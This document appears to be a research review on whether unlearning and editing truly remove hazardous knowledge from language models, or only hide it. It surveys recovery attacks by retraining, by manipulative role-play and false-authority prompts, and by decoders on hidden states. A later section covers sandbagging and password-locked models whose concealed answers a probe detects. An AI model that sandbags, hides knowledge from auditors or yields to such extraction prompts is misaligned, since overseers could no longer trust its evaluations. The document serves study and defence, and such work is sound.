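*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes the problem as common to all editing algorithms and attributes it partly to how a model represents relations internally. Xu and colleagues tested facts that an edit adds. When an edit deletes a fact, the model may still answer correctly when asked about it in reverse. For instance, a model might stop naming the author of a piece of malware but still name the malware when asked what that author wrote.

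Other facts should change because they follow from the edited one. If Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a set of 5,000 edits to test such consequences. They tried three popular editing methods on five models and found poor results on most of their six criteria, although larger models did better. Again, stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

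One of Cohen and colleagues' criteria for an edit is whether it carries over to an entity's other names. A change to the siblings of the musician Prince, for example, should also apply to Prince Roger Nelson. Deleting a fact about a chemical or a piece of malware under one name might leave it available under another. A model could also infer a deleted fact from related ones. Deleting the Space Needle's city may leave intact the facts that it was built for the 1962 World's Fair and that the fair took place in Seattle. Cohen and colleagues expect edits to popular entities to affect more related facts, so a fact about a notorious toxin might be especially hard to remove completely.

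The deleted fact itself can also survive. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) tested facts that editing methods such as ROME had supposedly removed from GPT-J, and recovered them 38% of the time, counting a fact as recovered if the right answer was among a limited number of candidates. The paper found traces of the deleted facts in intermediate hidden states, and that deleting the answer to one question might not delete it for a reworded version. The traces resemble what Gottesman and Geva saw after further training, when information remained in the middle of the model although the later layers no longer used it.

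More recent work is even less encouraging. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovered about 80% of the overwritten facts it tested, across three models and five editing techniques, without reversing the changes to the weights.

According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), a ROME edit changes a weight matrix in a distinctive way that can reveal which layer was edited. An auditor with access to the weights might use this to detect that a developer had altered something, but not to confirm that the original fact was gone.

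### Facts spread over many neurons

Causal tracing works with whole layers or hidden states. Looking at individual neurons might give a more precise location, but a fact may not have one. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer recall neuron by neuron. Later researchers cite the work as evidence that models spread recall over many neurons.

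Earlier work had mostly described neurons by the texts that make them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap also examined what each neuron adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

Recall was usually distributed, since making a model get a fact wrong typically required changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still tell what they contributed. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

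In one example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the model recalls the password cracker John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is consistent, but an auditor who saw it fire would learn only that it was promoting "John", not that the model knew anything about password crackers. The automatic description of what makes the neuron fire doesn't mention the name.

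This may be compatible with Yona and colleagues' finding that much of a model's recall about Barack Obama depends on a single neuron, although the two seem to conflict. One neuron could help to identify the entity, and so affect everything the model recalls about it, while each fact depends on many other neurons. Disabling that one neuron would then make the model seem ignorant without deleting the facts.

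Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire make stronger claims for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on the chosen thresholds. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that short descriptions could predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%.

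That result doesn't mean that facts sit in a small number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a follow-up by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep if its error was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token grew about twentyfold. Average error is also a poor test for rare knowledge, because a model could lose every fact it had about an obscure toxin and still predict ordinary text almost as well.

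In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing how a model reaches an answer takes about as few MLP neurons as SAE features. If this result holds up, auditors could study neurons directly instead of relying on an SAE dictionary that might lack the right feature. But this would mainly help them understand how a model recalls a fact while it is doing so. To confirm that a fact had been removed, they would need to know that no remaining combination of neurons could produce it, which is harder to establish when more neurons are involved in recalling it.

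### Does switching off a feature remove what it marks?

Features might be better targets than neurons for removing a fact. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the two in Gemma 2 2B and 9B on facts from a public dataset. For each fact, they set the most active features or neurons to zero and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the smaller model, removing features lowered it by about 85% and removing neurons by about 45%. The results in the larger model were similar, and removing one feature lowered the probability by around 60%.

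Chen and colleagues then used features to erase private information. They report that this succeeded more often than neuron-based methods, held up better when they reworded the questions, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. This is some of the best recent evidence that locating knowledge can help remove it.

The comparison may favour features, though. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, which loses some information even when no feature is removed, whereas to remove a neuron they only set its activation to zero. A lower probability for the right answer also shows only that the model used the features when it answered, not that the features contained the fact.

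By contrast, when Farrell and colleagues set a biology feature to zero in Gemma 2B, the model's answer didn't change. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues removed the features most active on a particular fact and tested whether the model could produce the answer. Farrell and colleagues removed one feature for a broad topic and asked a multiple-choice question, so the model only had to pick the correct answer from four options.

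The model chose a wrong option only when Farrell and colleagues forced the feature far below zero, to a value it never takes naturally. When they repeated this with the four options in all 24 possible orders, the model was still right in five, close to the six or so expected from guessing. But the model was confident in its answers, and a model that lacks a fact should be unsure. The researchers distinguish between destroying information, which should lead to guessing, and replacing it with something else.

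The researchers also tested whether the feature's own direction mattered. Whenever a chosen biology feature fired, they pushed the hidden state along the direction of a random feature instead of its own. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B, so the effect there depended at least partly on the original directions. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked about as well as the real ones. The features in that model may have mainly detected biology questions, and almost any large push at that moment was enough to spoil the answer.

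Using several features at once lowered scores on many more questions, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, an established unlearning method that scrambles a model's hidden states on hazardous text. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the original knowledge is still in the model's weights.

In the 2026 paper *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, researchers suppressed a single feature for French in Google's Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French, but it could still understand the language, and its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning held up. The paper concludes that such interventions bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

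Producing and understanding a language are different skills, so the split between them may be sharper for French than for a single fact. Even so, a model might stop naming a dangerous entity, such as a toxin, in its replies and still use what it knows about the toxin when a document mentions it. An auditor who asked only direct questions would miss that remaining knowledge.

### Training features to stay silent

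All these interventions on features happen while the model runs, so anyone who controls the model can leave them out. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, tried to make the change permanent. Their method first compares hazardous texts with harmless texts from the same field and selects features that fire much more often and more strongly on the hazardous ones. It then trains the model to minimise

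$$L = \alpha L_{\text{unlearn}} + \beta L_{\text{retain}} + \gamma L_{\text{coherence}}.$$

The first term penalises any firing of the selected features on hazardous text. The second keeps the model's hidden states on harmless text close to the originals, and the third does the same for a few sentences that help the model keep writing fluently about the subject. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the three terms.

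Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to treat the hazardous subject as it would a harmless alternative. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The hazardous questions come from the biology part of WMDP and the harmless ones from school and college biology tests.

| Model | Questions | Original | RMU | ELM | CRISP |
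|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hazardous | 68% | 35% | 41% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless | 77% | 68% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hazardous | 55% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmless | 55% | 49% | 41% | 54% |

CRISP's main advantage is precision. In Gemma, the other methods lowered the hazardous-knowledge score slightly more, but CRISP did far less damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. It also left the models more fluent. Given a harmless opening about how viruses replicate, the Llama model trained with ELM wrote "blah blah blah", while the CRISP version continued sensibly. Locating the relevant features therefore seems to help a developer change a model's behaviour without harming nearby knowledge.

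It is less clear whether the training removes the hazardous knowledge. The paper says that it does, and calls the change persistent because it is in the weights, but a permanent change can still suppress knowledge without removing it. The training rewards the model for keeping a chosen set of features inactive. A low score on multiple-choice questions doesn't show whether the model lost the facts or now represents them in directions the SAE doesn't cover. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on cybersecurity material appear to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

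This kind of training also makes the features much less useful to an auditor. Before training, a "toxins" feature that stays off may be weak evidence that the model isn't drawing on knowledge of toxins, but afterwards it may be off only because the developer trained it to be. To learn anything about removal, the auditor needs a signal that the training didn't target, such as a new probe trained on the altered model's hidden states.

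## Do models trained to forget hazardous material still hold it?

With CRISP, someone must first choose the right features. Most unlearning methods skip that step and use a forget set to train the model, or a few of its layers, until it stops answering well. The stated goal, as in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), is to match a model trained without that set. But the training optimises an objective that is easier to measure, and a model can do well on it without losing the knowledge.

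### What the training rewards

Ordinary training raises the probability a model gives to the text it reads. Gradient ascent, one of the earliest unlearning methods, lowers that probability for text in the forget set. It minimises $\log P(y \mid x)$, where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. This logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the answer has become improbable, and often damages the model's other abilities. A variant called gradient difference limits the damage by adding ordinary training on harmless text.

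Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) treats the old answer as one the model should disprefer. It compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the original model:

$$r = \frac{P_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure to lower the answer's probability fades. At the start, $r = 1$ and NPO applies as much pressure as gradient ascent. As $r$ approaches zero, so do the loss and the pressure, which makes NPO more stable than gradient ascent. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.

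RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, acts on hidden states instead of answers. Before training, the developer picks a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and a constant $c$ that sets how far to push. The training then minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert \mathbf{h}(\text{hazardous text}) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \mathbf{h}(\text{harmless text}) - \mathbf{h}_0(\text{harmless text}) \rVert^2,$$

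where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer, $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the same state in the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first term drags the hidden states on hazardous text towards a meaningless point. The second keeps everything else where it was.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, concluded that RMU mostly works by flooding the model's hidden states with "junk" when the text is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. Removing the junk mostly restored coherence.

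Gradient ascent and NPO reward a low probability for the answer, and RMU rewards disturbed hidden states. A model can meet these objectives either by losing the fact or by learning something new that interferes with recalling it, so none of them measures whether the information is gone.

### Facts that can't be inferred from one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to tell these two outcomes apart. They began with a precise definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and a model trained there. If both models then go through unlearning that truly removes the date, nothing about the finished weights should depend on which year was correct. In symbols,

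$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

where $\theta$ is the trained model's weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, $Y$ the correct answer, and $I$ the mutual information, meaning how much one quantity reveals about the other.

Nobody can compute how much information a real model still holds after being trained to forget it, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a simulated attacker. They took a set of facts that a model had supposedly forgotten and split it at random. The attacker trained the model further on one part, and the researchers then tested the model on the other. If the facts were still in the model but harder to reach, retraining on some of them might make the rest accessible again.

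This only works if the facts are independent. If the attacker teaches the model that a toxin comes from a certain plant, the model might infer which family of toxins it belongs to and answer a test question about that correctly. Many earlier tests had this weakness because they retrained and tested a model on the same kind of material. Deeb and Roger therefore used the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP filtered to remove questions that relied on the same information. They also invented random birthdays to be sure that no fact helped with another.

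The score was a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same attack}}$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the attack's recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The versions tested had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, the attack recovered most of the dates.

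The 88% is the share of accuracy recovered, not the share of facts. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter right by guessing, so the recovery rate can't fall to zero even after perfect erasure. If the original model hypothetically scored 80%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31%, which is far below 88%.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the researchers taught the model shortly before trying to remove them. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. Those two methods look fairly close to real removal, because a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same attack. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, where the model also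 learns about invented authors late, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for a real pathogen that appeared throughout the model's original training.

The researchers also tested whether the attack could recover knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be there. Accuracy on the "forgotten" birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82%. The attack brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. Few verification methods have had a positive control this good, although the knowledge was hidden in an artificial way.

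A failed attack would still not prove that the facts had been removed. If training hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some might leave the others hidden. The method also suits a list of unrelated facts much better than a single entity. Facts a model knows about one toxin, such as its source, structure and effects, tend to be related, and an auditor would struggle to find even a few dozen that couldn't be inferred from one another.

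### Scoring answers instead of letters

Deeb and Roger tested models from the outside by retraining them and checking what knowledge returned. Two years later, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after unlearning, using public models that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

They also scored the test without WMDP's answer letters, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. A model can do badly at choosing letters for reasons unrelated to the facts, for instance because unlearning has disrupted its handling of multiple-choice questions. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the 1,987 questions when they had to choose a letter. Without the letters, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer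 first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Ranking the right answer first among four is a lenient test. A model might do it from general knowledge of computing, or because correct answers often sound more sensible than wrong ones. Even before unlearning, it could have worked out some of the answers it got right. So a model that still ranks the right answer first on most of those questions may not hold each of the facts, let alone be able to recite them, but its score of 25% when answering by letter is poor evidence of ignorance.

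The neurons showed two patterns of suppression. In the first, text about cybersecurity triggers something that unlearning added, which disrupts the model's calculation much as RMU's junk does. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only when a particular cue appears. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test produced this pattern.

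In the second pattern, the model seems to compute the answer partway through its layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. Models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to resist tampering) all showed this pattern. In these models, a group of neurons that had been active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times more active with TAR.

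The researchers tested these explanations by returning neurons to their earlier state. In several of the unlearned models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons put some suppressed answers back in first place. In the companion study, making a model lose a single fact required removing between 44 and 273 neurons, for 15 of the 18 facts tested. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to hold a large body of cybersecurity knowledge, and seem much more likely to have been blocking it.

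Another intervention gives stronger evidence that the knowledge remains. In models trained with the methods K-FADE and CUT, questions about cybersecurity shifted the hidden states in one consistent direction. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Cancelling a shift only removes something, whereas restoring neurons to an earlier state might conceivably put some information back. The model must therefore already have had the information needed to rank those answers.

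The K-FADE and CUT figures suggest that the headline result, 14 of 23, may be a minimum. Before the intervention, these models ranked the right answer first on fewer than half the questions. If the percentages refer to the same questions as the main test, these models were among the nine that seemed to have forgotten, and at least some of those nine still held hidden knowledge.

The first pattern is harder for an auditor to deal with. If the subject matter triggers the disruption, any question about a piece of malware will set it off, and the auditor will read disrupted activations. A feature for that malware might stay inactive only because the surrounding text triggered the disruption.

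### New neurons over old knowledge

A study of famous people found the same thing by measuring what each neuron contributes. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, asked models questions such as which country Donald Trump is from, and estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer by

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and the second factor is how much the answer's probability changes when that activation rises slightly. A positive $A_i$ means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means it opposes it.

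Erasing knowledge should weaken the neurons that support the answer. In most of the unlearned models, however, opposition to the answer grew substantially more than support fell. Yang and colleagues call the neurons that newly oppose the answer "spurious unlearning neurons". The original neurons still support the answer, so it can return if later training disturbs the new ones. These influence scores are approximate because they extrapolate from a tiny change in one neuron at a time, but they agree well with the overactive neurons that Shone and Dunlap later found.

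Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy, SSIUU, which penalises any growth in opposition to the answer during unlearning, so that training can lower the answer's probability only by weakening its support. To test it, they trained the unlearned models further on either a tenth of the forget set or 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the forgotten people. The table shows the percentage of forgotten questions the models then answered correctly. All had scored 0% before this further training.

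| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2 3B, part of forget set | Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B, part of forget set | Qwen 2.5 3B, ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% | 5% | 13% |

Gradient ascent and RMU clearly left much of the knowledge in the models. The 64% for gradient ascent in Qwen is especially striking because nobody was trying to recover the forgotten facts. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could bring them back by accident.

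The lower figures are harder to interpret. Each question had three options, so a model that had lost the facts and guessed would get about a third right. Most of the recoveries after ordinary instructions are no higher than that, so they may not be recoveries at all. A score of 5% is suspiciously far below chance, and a model that scores that low may still be avoiding the right answer. SSIUU held up best in this comparison, but its scores don't look like those of a model that has lost the facts.

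Retraining on 30% of the forget set instead of 10% brought back more of the forgotten material in Qwen, where SSIUU's figure rose from 5% to 29% and NPO's from 23% to 48%. In Llama, neither figure changed by more than a percentage point.

SSIUU trains directly on the influence scores, so an auditor couldn't use them to certify the resulting model, just as they couldn't use CRISP's silenced features. Only the retraining results are independent of what SSIUU optimised.

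### Prompts alone can be enough

All these recoveries required access to the model's weights or the ability to train it. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested what someone could recover through prompts alone. They taught Llama 3.2 3B about TOFU's 200 fictional authors, then used the unlearning methods NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO to make it forget two of them.

Several methods did very well on TOFU's own measure of forgetting, scoring above 0.91 out of 1 in a statistical comparison with a model that was never trained on the two authors. That comparison has limited power to detect a difference, though, because it used only 40 questions about them.

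A second language model then wrote manipulative prompts in eight styles, such as role play and false claims of authority, and revised those that failed. A third model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of replies leaked information, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

The best of the four methods reduced leakage by less than 15 percentage points. The leakage rates are reported to more decimal places than the measurements justify. A reply counted as a leak if the judge scored it above 0.2 on its leakage scale, so a partial answer could qualify. People who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. Some prompt styles, such as multiple choice, may also supply part of the answer. The leakage rate for a model that was never trained on the two authors would show how much of the total came from the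 prompts.

Asking the same questions politely in seven other languages produced only 2.95% leakage. An auditor who ran only that check would have concluded that the model had forgotten the authors. The result may be weak evidence about unlearning, because the model had learned about these authors in English and might have struggled to answer in Hindi or Arabic even before unlearning.

The results for birthdays and authors differ somewhat. Deeb and Roger found that two of their methods removed late-taught facts fairly well, whereas Gupta and colleagues recovered such facts without any retraining. These findings may not conflict, because the only method the studies share is RMU, which did badly in both. The researchers' post on Microsoft's blog, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes the problem as a gap between information looking forgotten and being resistant to recovery.

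### When hiding is good enough

Hiding knowledge can still be worth doing. Most people who use a model through a website can't retrain it or inspect its neurons, and few will spend an afternoon devising prompts. If such a user asks about a toxin and gets nothing useful, the developer has prevented some harm, even if the knowledge remains in the weights. Deeb and Roger accept this, describing removal as a stronger property than safety requires, since making the information hard enough to reach may suffice. They object that developers struggle to measure that difficulty and tend to overestimate it, as the leakage rates in the Microsoft study illustrate.

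Removing too much knowledge also has drawbacks. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that much hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity has beneficial uses, and that a model may be able to combine harmless facts for a harmful purpose. Deleting everything that could contribute to harm would hurt the doctors and security engineers who rely on the same facts. A developer might reasonably prefer to keep the knowledge in the model behind a block that it can lift for trusted users.

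This case is much weaker for a model whose weights are public. Anyone can train it further, so a safeguard that fails under ordinary retraining offers little protection against someone who wants the knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (September 2025) described all existing unlearning techniques as easy to reverse. Developers have also tried to make retraining harder. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had undergone one such method, RepNoise, and it became as accurate as the original model given the same training.

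Methods have improved since then, but unevenly. SSIUU resisted retraining better than the older methods, and nine of the 23 cybersecurity models passed the answer-probability test, though some of them probably should have failed. Yang and colleagues tested models with 3 billion weights on facts about celebrities and invented authors, which may be easier or harder to erase than technical facts. A detail about a rare toxin might appear in two documents, compared with thousands for a celebrity's nationality.

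A low WMDP score after unlearning is reasonable evidence about what a casual user will get from the model, but it is close to worthless as evidence about what the model still holds, at least for the methods these studies examined. Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show what the model kept about any one program. To find out, an auditor would need to measure the model's knowledge of that program in a way that the suppression doesn't distort.

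## Can a probe tell hidden knowledge from erased knowledge?

Two papers from September 2026 give nearly opposite answers. Dingeto searched models' hidden states for the answer they recognised as correct. The signal stayed strong in models that were hiding an answer and mostly disappeared after unlearning, which suggests that a probe can tell hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. But Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders on the hidden states of unlearned models and recovered much of what the models had supposedly forgotten. Both papers tested Zephyr 7B on WMDP biology questions after unlearning with RMU, a method that scrambles hidden states on hazardous text.

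### Reading which answer a model recognises

Dingeto's Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR) adapts the Concealed Information Test, a technique for questioning suspects. In that test, an examiner presents the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. PIR gives a model a multiple-choice question and looks for the option that the model's hidden states mark as correct, whatever the model replies.

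To find the signal, PIR starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it is under no pressure to conceal anything. It records the hidden state at the last token of every option and averages the difference between right and wrong ones:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(\mathbf{x}_{q,\text{right}} - \overline{\mathbf{x}}_{q,\text{wrong}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the set of questions, $\mathbf{x}_{q,\text{right}}$ is the hidden state for the right option of question $q$, and $\overline{\mathbf{x}}_{q,\text{wrong}}$ is the average hidden state over its wrong options. For a new question, PIR computes $r_j = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j$ for each option $j$ and picks the option with the highest $r_j$.

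The direction $\mathbf{w}$ probably contains few facts itself. With only ten known questions, PIR picked the right answer 82% of the time, and a direction learned from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, worked almost as well on WMDP as one learned from WMDP itself. The wording of the options doesn't explain the results either. In one model trained to sandbag, a predictor given only the options' text scored 0.30, compared with 0.82 for PIR.

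Dingeto first told eight models from five families to answer wrongly on purpose. PIR found the concealed answer with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy. When the models didn't know the answer, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and had mostly faded near the output, so an auditor who read only the last layers would have missed it.

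PIR also worked on models with more lasting forms of concealment. It scored 0.85 on a Gemma 2 9B model trained to sandbag, and 0.93 on one that other researchers had trained to answer properly only when given a password. Open-ended questions are harder because PIR must build its own answer options from the model's responses. On these, it scored 0.74 for a model trained to sandbag on trivia, but a text-only predictor scored 0.68.

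A steering test checked whether models use this direction. Adding $\mathbf{w}$ at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that promotes the option's letter in the output had no effect. Recognition therefore seems to influence the answer before the model selects a letter. But steering usually failed, and Dingeto doesn't claim that the model needs this direction to answer. If the model can answer without it, the model could still hold a fact that PIR fails to detect.

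### What happened after unlearning

The signal fell sharply in every unlearned model. The table shows how often PIR picked the right answer on WMDP questions before and after unlearning.

| Model | Unlearning method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr 7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 |

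After unlearning, the scores for Gemma and Qwen are close to 0.35, the level for questions whose answers those models never knew. The score for Zephyr drops only partway, and Dingeto describes the NPO result as partial.

One experiment makes the drop harder to interpret. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, the cybersecurity score fell to 0.34, but biology also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51. The unlearning may have accidentally removed some chemistry knowledge, or it may have disturbed the hidden states enough to make remaining knowledge harder for PIR to read. Such a disturbance might also explain part of the cybersecurity drop.

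Dingeto's conclusion that unlearning erases knowledge also depends on a fairly lenient definition of erasure, under which knowledge counts as erased if prompts can't recover it, even if further training can. Some unlearned models may not meet even that standard, since Gupta and colleagues used prompts alone to recover facts about invented authors from models unlearned with RMU and NPO. They used different models and questions, so their results don't directly contradict Dingeto's, but the results make it risky to assume that RMU and NPO erase knowledge by Dingeto's definition.

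### How outputs can hide what the hidden state contains

Reisizadeh and colleagues begin with a theorem about a model's last step. This step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so moving the hidden state along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change them and can't be detected from the outputs.

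Let $S$ be the sensitive content, such as the correct answer to a question. The researchers split the hidden state $R$ into parts:

$$R = \mathbf{r}_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,\mathbf{v} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}_0$ is the average hidden state, $\mu_S$ is the amount along $\mathbf{v}$ that depends on the answer, $\zeta$ is random variation along $\mathbf{v}$ with variance $\tau^2$, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is everything at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. They measure how sensitive the last step is to $\mathbf{v}$ by

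$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\left|(W\mathbf{v})_i - \lambda\right|,$$

which is zero when a move along $\mathbf{v}$ shifts all the scores equally. The theorem then gives two bounds:

$$I(S;R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$I$ is mutual information, $Z$ is the token the model outputs, $C$ is the text it has read so far, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ spreads across different answers. The information in the hidden state has a minimum that doesn't depend on $W$, while the information in the output approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does. In principle, training could therefore remove all of this information from the output by changing only the model's last step.

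The theorem shows that this kind of hiding is possible, but not that any unlearning method produces it. Its assumptions are also somewhat unrealistic, since it treats $\zeta$ as noise unrelated to the text, whereas a model normally computes the same hidden state each time it reads the same text. The two bounds are also not fully comparable, because only the bound on outputs excludes what the text itself reveals about $S$. A hidden state that encoded only the question would still carry information about $S$, since different questions have different answers. The experiments are therefore more important than the theorem.

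### Recovering answers from unlearned models

The researchers trained a decoder for each layer of an unlearned model to write out the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. Each decoder began as a copy of the model's last step. They trained each decoder on 80% of the forget set's questions and tested it on the remaining 20%.

One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish (the answer is 2005). Llama 2 7B answered "2004" after unlearning with NPO and "2000" after unlearning with SimNPO. Decoders that read a layer shortly before the output gave 2005 for both models.

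The pattern was similar on all three benchmarks:

- **TOFU.** The researchers counted an answer as recovered if it implied the correct one. For almost every method, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B leaked more about the invented authors than its replies did.
- **MUSE.** NPO cut the overlap between the model's replies and the original news articles from 56.3 to 0.3 out of 100, but decoders recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers.
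- **WMDP.** The researchers turned the biology questions into open ones, and another language model graded the answers. Zephyr revealed almost nothing in its replies after gradient difference, NPO or SimNPO, yet decoders recovered substantial hazardous content from its hidden states.

When the decoders had to write out answers on the WMDP test, they recovered more from the RMU model than from the SimNPO and NPO models. RMU had looked like the best method on the multiple-choice version, where it lowered Zephyr's score to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. The original WMDP paper had also found that linear probes recovered little from RMU models.

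### Did the decoders learn some of the answers themselves?

The training and test questions were very likely about the same entities. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, and Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting it by question, not by author. With a random split, a typical author would have about 16 questions in the training data and four in the test data.

A decoder could therefore have inferred some test answers from related facts in its training questions, even if the unlearned model had lost all knowledge of the author. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using unrelated facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues also don't report a comparison with a model that had never learned about the authors, so we can't tell how much of the leakage came from the unlearned models.

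Shared entities are a weaker explanation for the MUSE results, because a decoder that can identify an article's topic still can't easily predict its exact wording. So the decoders probably did recover some information from the models. But the split makes the TOFU result hard to use. An auditor checking whether a model holds a fact about a toxin can't rely on a decoder trained on 16 other facts about that toxin.

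### Why the two papers disagree

PIR is a much weaker probe than a decoder because it reads a single direction, while a decoder is a matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary. RMU's random push could easily disrupt the direction PIR reads and leave the information recoverable from other directions.

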